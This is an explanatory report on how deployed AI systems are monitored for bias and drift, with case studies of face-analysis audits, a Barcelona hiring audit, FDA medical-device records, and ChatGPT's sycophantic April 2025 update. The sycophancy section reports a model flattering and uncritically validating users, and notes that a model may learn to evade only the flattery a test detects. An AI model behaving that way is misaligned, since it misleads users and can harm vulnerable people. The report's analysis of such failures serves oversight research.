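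Methods for monitoring AI systems after launch are still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers to collect the difficulties that practitioners face. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, does not measure how often monitoring fails, but it is a good guide to what practitioners think they cannot yet do.

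### Five ways to check a live system

Automatic measures are usually the cheapest. Software logs inputs and outputs and calculates figures such as the share of applicants recommended each week. A gradual change in these figures is a sign of drift, but the company can't tell from the figures alone what changed. A hiring tool may recommend fewer people because a new version is stricter or because weaker candidates are applying. Averages can also hide a change. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers and software developers use the same models for very different work, so a fault that affects only lesson plans may barely change the overall figure.

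A company can also draw a random sample of real conversations and have people, or another language model, grade them. This works well for faults that show within one conversation, such as an insult or dangerous advice. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a model may grade differently after its developer updates it. Anthropic's tool Clio instead sorts a batch of conversations into clusters and has the company's model, Claude, label them. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but according to Rao and colleagues it cannot definitively determine what users intended.

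Complaints and incident reports cost the company little, but they depend on someone noticing a problem and knowing where to report it.

Repeat audits run the same test at intervals. If the test cases stay the same, any lasting change in the results must come from the system, but the audit will then miss a bias that arises because the users have changed. New York's follow-up audits had a different problem, since many readers could not tell whether the data or the software was new.

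Finally, outsiders can test the live product without the company's help, as Facebook's critics did by buying adverts. In a well-known case, outside testers found a large error in software that analyses faces.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, which included far more darker-skinned people than earlier test sets. Error rates differed greatly between groups.

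| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs do not explain the gap. The South African pictures were consistent in quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types, and the only people Microsoft's program got wrong in them were darker-skinned women.

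Testing on a few dozen photographs from each group would have exposed errors this large before launch. But darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an existing benchmark for face analysis. Even a 35% error rate among them would have added just 1.5 percentage points to a program's overall error rate on a similar benchmark. Companies that looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed these errors.

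Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

This suggests, but does not prove, that public criticism pushed the three named companies to act. Nobody had run the test on Amazon's and Kairos's software in 2017, so those programs may have improved too. The improvement was also uneven. IBM roughly halved the gap between its best and worst groups, but a gap of about 17 points remained.

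Outsiders could easily demonstrate the error because anyone who submitted the same photographs to the same version should have got much the same results. A bias that builds up in one person's conversations, or over a year of retraining, is much harder to reproduce.

### Why gradual bias slips past

A careers chatbot might suggest the same salaries to men and women at launch. After a year of retraining on users' ratings, it might suggest £500 less to women than to men with the same experience, on an average of about £40,000.

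The company could detect this gap if it knew which users were women. If suggestions to people in similar jobs have a standard deviation of £8,000, the company would need about 4,000 replies to each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot produces that many quickly. But most chatbots have no reliable record of their users' sex, so the company can calculate only the overall average. If half the users were women, that average would fall by £250, and rising wages or a change in who uses the service could easily hide the drop.

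Asking users for their sex, race or religion would help, but it would also create a store of sensitive data. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Even without names, the times and activities in an incident report can help someone identify a user. A company that sells its chatbot to other businesses may also have promised not to share their conversations, which would keep that evidence from outside auditors.

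The company doesn't have the ground truth either. It might learn what salary a user got if she returned months later to tell the chatbot, but by then the company may have replaced the model that advised her. The figure could also be misleading. If women ask for less because of the chatbot's advice and employers agree, their salaries will seem to confirm the advice.

Grading a sample of conversations would probably not reveal the problem, because £39,500 is a reasonable suggestion to a grader who doesn't know what the chatbot would have told a man. The company could swap in a man's name and generate a second reply, as OpenAI did. But a woman might reveal her sex by mentioning her maternity leave, which is harder to change without changing the question.

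Like Ashley with her crashing program, she never sees the other reply, so she has no reason to complain and may be satisfied with the advice. A pop-up survey would not help much because, as a workshop participant warned, most people ignore these surveys and the unhappy ones answer.

Journalists are unlikely to write about a fault that nobody complains about. Such a fault also stays out of most public databases of AI incidents, because these mainly collect news events, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that social media favours faults that make a funny or shocking post, while some serious faults affect few users and are hard to turn into one. ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 was unusually easy to illustrate in a post.

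Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people and AI as under-researched. Workshop participants wanted to know how to document changes in users' behaviour after they use a system. Interactions between people and systems made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which the NIST researchers interpret as a possible sign that the subject is understudied. A company that monitors only the model's outputs would not notice, for example, that its users had started asking for lower salaries.

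### Which baseline?

When a company does know which groups its users belong to, whether it catches a gradual bias depends heavily on the baseline it measures against. In the earlier job advert example, men started with 51% of the showings and gained a little each time the website retrained its software. Suppose the site sets an alarm for when men's share has risen by three percentage points.

| The alarm compares men's share with | It first sounds at |
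|---|---|
| The previous round | Never |
| Three rounds earlier | Round 27 |
| Twelve rounds earlier | Round 16 |
| Launch | Round 15 |

Men's share never rises by three points in a single round, so the first alarm never goes off, even when women have almost stopped seeing the advert. The alarm that compares each round with launch goes off when men's share reaches 54.2%, early enough to correct the software before most of the harm occurs.

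A company can make the first mistake unintentionally if it resets the baseline with every new version, because it is then comparing each round with the last. Starting to monitor late also hides part of the change. If the site takes its first measurement at round 24, when men already have 59.7% of the showings, the alarm goes off at round 27 and shows a rise of three points, although the rise since launch is almost 12.

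Even a baseline from launch won't reveal a bias that was already there. If men had started with 70% of the showings and stayed there, none of these alarms would have sounded. The site also needs to compare the share with a fixed standard, such as the four-fifths rule, as a prelaunch audit does.

### Small changes and false alarms

These alarms work as described only if the site knows men's share exactly. If it checks a random sample of 1,000 showings each round, chance will move the measured share by about 1.6 points in a typical round. An alarm set at three points above launch will then sound by mistake about once every 35 rounds, even if the true share stays at 51%. The alarm that compares consecutive rounds will no longer be silent, but early on it will sound about once every 11 rounds by chance.

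A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can separate a small lasting change from this noise. Each round, the monitor adds the amount by which the latest measurement exceeds the baseline, minus a small allowance, to a running total. Roy and colleagues write it as

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + (S_t - \mu_0) - \kappa)$$

where $S_t$ is the latest measurement, $\mu_0$ the baseline and $\kappa$ the allowance. The total returns to zero when the measurements stay near the baseline, but grows when they are repeatedly a little too high. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

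For the advert, take an allowance of 0.8 points. If men's measured share follows its expected path, the alarms sound at these times:

| Alarm | Sounds at | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one round 3 points above launch | Round 15 | About 1 in 35 rounds |
| Any one round 4.75 points above launch | Round 19 | About 1 in 750 rounds |
| Cumulative total above 7.5 points | Round 14 | About 1 in 750 rounds |
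| Cumulative total above 4 points | Round 12 | About 1 in 75 rounds |

At the same rate of false alarms, the cumulative method detects a change five rounds sooner than the ordinary one. Lowering its threshold makes detection another two rounds faster but makes false alarms ten times as common. False alarms matter more when a site monitors many adverts. With 200 adverts, one false alarm per advert every 35 rounds adds up to about six per round, and staff might start ignoring them. Roy and colleagues report both the delay in detecting a real change and the average time between false alarms, because a monitor can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

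The baseline matters for cumulative methods too. The monitor in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adds up only the part of a gap in selection rates that exceeds 11 percentage points. If a gap grew from 2 points to 10, the monitor's total would stay at zero. Roy and colleagues measure changes from the starting gap, so their method could detect this growth. Both papers used drift that the researchers created, so neither shows how well its method works on the slower, messier changes in a real product.

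Repeating an ordinary significance test over time adds false alarms, just as testing many groups does. At 5% significance, independent weekly tests have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem in systems where one language model grades another's work. On two datasets, a rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, gave false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs without drift. A better-calibrated traditional method kept false alarms down but missed a subtle real change, in which the grading model became more lenient.

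The paper's own method is an "anytime-valid" sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. It gave false alarms in about 3% of runs without drift and detected 83% to 100% of real changes, depending on the dataset and the type of change. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies sequential testing to auditors who can send a system only a limited number of queries. This would suit outsiders, who often have to pay for each query or stay under a usage limit.

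### Pooling individual reports

Sequential tests can also find a pattern in complaints that look unremarkable one at a time. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database where people report bad experiences with a particular system. The test checks whether any group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the system's users.

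One version of the test works like a series of bets. Suppose a tenth of a bank's loan applicants are under 25, and the bank wants an alarm if they submit more than 15% of the complaints. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and stakes part of it on each complaint. If the complaint comes from someone under 25, the gambler's money grows by 34%, and otherwise it shrinks by 6%. When exactly 15% of complaints come from the under-25s, the gambler breaks even on average:

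$$0.15 \times 1.34 + 0.85 \times 0.94 = 1$$

In that case the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so reaching it is good evidence that the true share is above 15%. If the true share is 30%, the gambler typically reaches £20 after about 67 complaints. With 50 groups to check, the target rises to £1,000 for each group to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

A bias that starts late takes longer to detect. If the under-25s submit only a tenth of the first 100 complaints, the gambler's £1 shrinks to about 7p. If their share then jumps to 30%, the test would need about 127 more complaints instead of 67. Dai and colleagues adjust the stake after every report, which limits these losses. But their basic model assumes that each group's share of the reports stays constant, so it doesn't directly describe a growing bias.

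The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of vaccine side effects. When the researchers fed them in by order of arrival, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Two other versions of the test needed 34 and 69 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

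Mortgages were harder. To find groups whose financially healthy members were often refused loans, the researchers took real US loan applications from 2019 and simulated which rejected applicants would complain. If all of them complained, the betting test needed an average of 519 complaints to flag a group with the alarm set at 1.2 times the group's expected share, and almost 10,000 with it set at 1.8 times. The groups flagged at the lower setting were, on average, 1.65 times as likely to be refused as the whole population.

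The method can go wrong if the people who complain are not the ones who were treated unfairly. In one simulation, applicants with worse finances were more likely to complain. With the alarm set at 1.6 times the expected share, the fastest version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 1.05 times normal. The betting test needed six times as many complaints, but the groups it flagged had 1.71 times the normal risk.

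Differences in reporting can also hide a bias. If women experience a fault twice as often as men but are half as likely to report it, the two sexes will send equal numbers of reports and the test will not detect the difference. Dai and colleagues deal with this by assuming a limit on how much reporting varies. For example, if a group submits at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk must be at least 1.4 times the average. The database alone cannot establish whether such an assumption is correct, and the women using the careers chatbot might submit no reports.

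Users can get around this by sharing ordinary records as well as complaints. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers. Drivers can't tell from their own pay whether others earn more for similar work, but the pooled data helped them organise and led to legislation. A similar project for chatbots could collect volunteers' sex, experience and the salary suggestions they received. Volunteers would not need to suspect a problem to take part, although they might not be typical users.

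Collecting reports does little good unless someone looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about banks and passes each one to the company, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. VAERS staff, by contrast, routinely check whether a vaccine side effect is being reported unusually often, and have discovered several side effects that way. Dai and colleagues know of no mainstream public reporting scheme for AI systems that pools reports in this way and acts on the results.

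### Five years of records from Barcelona

An audit of a public employment agency in Spain shows how much an organisation can learn from its existing records, and what it cannot learn if they are incomplete. The agency, Barcelona Activa, belongs to the city council and matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

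The overall figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the results were less even at the shortlisting stage:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
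| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

These gaps are large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, and the agency could have calculated them at any time from its own data. A monitor that tracked only the sex of the people hired would have missed them.

The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Impact ratios cannot detect this kind of exclusion, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. The agency may have failed to reach older people, or someone may have removed them from the data.

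The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in men's favor in 2017 to about 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell warns that this may not mean the process became fairer, because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. That fall probably explains only part of the change, since halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points. The rest could reflect fairer treatment or a change in who applied and for which jobs.

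A single audit in 2017 would therefore have given a much worse impression than one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor such systems continuously as well as auditing them periodically. The Barcelona figures support this recommendation, although her organisation, Eticas, has an interest in it because it carries out audits like this one. The figures also show that bias does not always grow when nobody intervenes, since the audit found no record of retraining or deliberate attempts to close the gap.

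The data could not show whether the disparities came from the software, the staff or the mix of candidates. About 24% of the records did not give the candidate's gender, and none included qualifications or experience. TalentClue did not disclose how it ranked candidates. Its search filters included sex and age, but nobody recorded when staff used them. The agency also did not save the search terms, the profiles each search excluded or the staff's reasons for choosing a shortlist. It could start to fix this by saving each search and its filters.

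## Why did ChatGPT's April 2025 update pass its checks?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after testing it in-house and on a small number of users. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. It had passed its checks because no formal test measured sycophancy and the user trial measured whether people liked the model.

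### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. OpenAI trains a model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

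The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

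As a hypothetical example, suppose a user proposes a bad business idea, and a candid reply's combined reward is 10 points higher than a flattering one's. Three changes each cut that lead by 4 points. Tested alone, each change leaves the candid reply 6 points ahead. Together, they put the flattering reply 2 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) likewise report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that staff traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges users had liked. None of these accounts describes a test that removed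 one change at a time, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

Sycophancy also has sources other than user ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, because a new reward can worsen a tendency the model already has, but they mean that removing the reward would not make a model candid.

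### What each check saw

OpenAI put the combined model through its usual release checks, including an A/B test, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
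| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy test | None in the release process | None |

Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

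The accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI heard a warning before launch but gave more weight to the favourable numbers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake.

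Measuring the flattery directly would have taken few cases. Suppose the old model flattered users inappropriately in 5% of replies and the new one in 10%. By the formula used earlier for hiring audits, graders would need about 430 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate rose only to 6%, they would need about 8,100 from each, which is still feasible if another model does the grading.

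### Why users' approval was the wrong measure

OpenAI's A/B test tried the update on real users before the full release, which laboratory tests usually don't do. It missed the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by thumbs-ups. A good result could show that the training had worked, but not that users were getting better advice.

Human ratings and return visits can both favor sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites research by Sharma and others in which human raters, and models trained on their ratings, frequently preferred sycophantic replies to truthful corrections. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI later withdrew.

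The 2026 experiments by Cheng and others on sycophantic replies suggest why the update passed. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the experiments involved 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were surer that they were right, and in one exploratory measure the share who apologised or admitted fault was 50% instead of 75%. Yet they trusted that chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Greater trust and more return visits would both have improved its results in an A/B test.

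### Four days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see a clear problem. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

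The public exposed the fault quickly because it was obvious in a single reply. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

Most trial users liked the model, which is consistent with the outcry. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so if 1% of them had strongly disliked the update, five million people might have complained. In a trial with 10,000 users, the same 1% would be 100 people, and slightly better ratings from the other 9,900 could easily outweigh theirs.

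Users might complain little about a milder form of sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees uncritically but doesn't grovel. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had 877 people across three samples rate chatbot conversations, and separated sycophancy into three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants viewed obsequiousness unfavourably and excitement favourably, but had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement.

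Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled the update back to a late-March version that was also too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but returning to an older version would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for psychological distress.

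The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases cannot establish how much sycophancy contributed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of psychologically harmed users, but a study of harmed users alone cannot establish whether sycophancy caused the harm either.

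OpenAI later measured the milder fault. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a new sycophancy test, where lower is better, and its replacement scored 0.052. So more than three months after the rollback, OpenAI was still offering a model whose sycophancy score was nearly three times that of its replacement.

### How far the lesson carries

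OpenAI's checks missed a glaring error in the withdrawn update, though prelaunch audits are commonly thought to catch such errors. The March version had a weaker skew, closer to what oversight after launch is thought to catch, but it remained in use for months. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot "more subtle or emerging issues, like changes in tone or style". The April case supports that only for changes that users find irritating.

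The update is also a poor example of bias that emerges after release, because the finished model was already sycophantic on 24 April. A feedback loop probably played a part, since users' ratings had shaped the model, but it did so before launch. A test with suitable questions could have detected the sycophancy.

Sycophancy can lead to unequal answers when groups hold different opinions, but it is not in itself unequal treatment. OpenAI's account also does not compare groups, so the episode is not evidence that ChatGPT discriminated against anyone.

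The problem with approval ratings also applies to group bias, probably more strongly. The women in the careers chatbot example would have no reason to click thumbs-down, and an A/B test that averages everyone's ratings would not reveal the gap in salary suggestions. The public would also be unlikely to expose the gap within days.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish each update's known limitations. These measures address the failures OpenAI described. Its earlier promise to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction is less reassuring, since people may stay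 satisfied with a chatbot that agrees with them.

The GPT-5 system card shows an improvement in method, because OpenAI's trial on real users now measured sycophancy as well as user approval. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages and on a random sample from early A/B tests. On the fixed messages, the new default model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In the A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

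OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes good results on similar tests harder to interpret. The model may have become more candid, or it may have learned to avoid only the forms of flattery that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, accepts that forcing sycophancy to be subtler is a large short-term improvement, but warns that sycophancy becomes more dangerous if people no longer notice it.

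Later cards emphasized related harms more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a model launched in October 2025, introduced a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which the simulated user responds to what the model writes. Its safety sections give no separate score for sycophancy. The card does report a test of gender stereotypes that changes the user's name, which found no meaningful difference from earlier models. OpenAI has also begun replaying recent conversations with unreleased models, a method it calls *Deployment Simulation*. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the model still had the company's highest sycophancy score.

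### What outside tests have found since

Outside researchers mostly test models through an API, the connection software developers use, rather than through the public chatbot. Klem and Peters (2026) compared the two in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They used 1,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and checked whether each model validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's version of events. They also presented 1,000 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model told both parties they were not at fault.

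| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

An auditor who used only the API would have underestimated sycophancy in three of the four products. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of the behaviour behind these totals may be ordinary tact. Telling both sides of a dispute that they are right is harder to defend, and ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often in the consumer product than through the API. DeepSeek's rate, by contrast, fell from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% in its product. Klem and Peters could not determine which product features caused the differences.

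These rates come from a later model and a different test, so they do not show that OpenAI's reported improvement was false. An earlier study by Kirgis and others, summarised by Klem and Peters, supports part of OpenAI's claim. In simulated 20-turn conversations on ChatGPT, the average intensity of overt praise was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. The overt flattery that users mocked in April 2025 may well have declined while subtler kinds of agreement remained common.

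A developer that adds a sycophancy test to its release process still has to decide which kind of sycophancy to measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring it and found that current research does not check them against how people perceive the replies. The choice of measure can reverse a model's ranking. Klem and Peters point to a benchmark, mainly about agreement on facts, that ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models also tested by the Reddit-based benchmark. The Reddit-based benchmark ranked Gemini the least sycophantic.

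## What does the record of medical AI show?

Medicine has unusually good public records of how well these checks work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the AI devices it allows onto the market, device recalls, and reported faults. These records show that evidence from before launch was often too thin to reveal bias, while reports and recalls after launch mostly concerned malfunctions. The best-documented failure was a sepsis warning tool, whose problems became clear when researchers at one hospital compared its predictions with patients' outcomes.

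### What the FDA asks for before launch

Software can count as a medical device even without hardware. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to market. Premarket approval is the strictest and applies mainly to devices that could cause serious harm. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Of the 691 AI devices the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 took the De Novo route and three had premarket approval.

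A developer using the 510(k) route does not have to provide independent clinical evidence for each new device. It compares the device with an older one, called the predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older product, so weak evidence can carry over from one device to the next. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI. Even a device its developer has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate, according to Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

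Windecker and colleagues read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024.

| What the documents reported | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| A study of clinical performance | 505 | 56% |
| – with a prospective design | 53 | 6% |
| – with data by sex | 145 | 16% |
| – with data by age group | 117 | 13% |
| That no such study took place | 218 | 24% |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 20% |

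In a prospective study, researchers decide what to measure and then follow new patients, instead of running the device on old records. Only 12 of the 53 prospective studies assigned patients at random. There may have been more prospective studies, since half of the 505 entries did not give their study design. But few developers measured whether patients got better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) gives a more recent count in its title.

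Lin and colleagues found that 60 of their 691 devices (9%) had a published comparison of performance between groups, and only 17 (2.5%) had one by race or ethnicity. The share with a comparison between groups rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19% for later ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found sex data for 43.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and race or ethnicity data for 15.5%. However, reporting how many women took part in a study does not show how well the device worked for them.

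A developer may also have compared groups and shown the results only to the FDA. As with New York's missing hiring audits, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was done but not published, or never done.

Many of the published studies were too small to detect a moderate bias. Among the devices for which Lin and colleagues found a sample size, the median was 300. Suppose a study of 300 patients includes 75 men and 75 women with the disease, and the device detects it in 90% of those men. By the formula used earlier for hiring audits, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate among women only if that rate was about 73% or less. For a small ethnic group, the gap would have to be larger.

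### Does thin testing lead to recalls?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. A recall can mean a correction as well as removal from the market.

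That percentage could exaggerate how early recalls happen, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late one. But the researchers also estimated the share of devices recalled over time, which accounts for this. About 3.4% were recalled in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two after that. Such early recalls suggest that many of the faults existed at launch.

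It is less clear that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied, and reports that developers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

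Most of that difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Hardware mattered more, as developers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so some of the link they found may come from machines that reached the market without a clinical study and later had mechanical faults.

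Recalls also reveal little about bias. Lin and colleagues list an example of a problem with each of the 40 recalled devices in their sample, including flipped images, wrong doses and short battery life. None of the examples involves a device that worked worse for one group of patients than for others.

### Why the FDA's report form misses bias

After launch, a developer must tell the FDA if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 such reports filed from 2010 to 2023.

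Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They are not necessarily the worst devices, because their developers may report more diligently than others. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

The 943 reports covered 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Neither death appears to have been related to the device. One injury report concerned a heart test that wrongly gave a patient a negative result, but the developer traced the mistake to a human analyst. All the reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date.

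The main problem is that each form describes a single event, and more complete forms would not solve it. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have the disease. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

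The form misses bias between groups in the same way. Suppose software that reads scans misses 10% of tumours in men and 15% in women. A doctor who discovers a missed tumour may report it, but has no reason to think that the patient's sex played a part. Even if every miss reached the database, an analyst would need to know how many men and women with tumours the software had examined to compare the miss rates.

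Gradual decline is no easier to report. A device's accuracy may fall without any malfunction if a hospital's patients slowly become less like those the developer trained it on. As Babic and colleagues point out, doctors may also stop paying attention to a tool they find unhelpful. No rule requires anyone to report that.

### The Epic sepsis model

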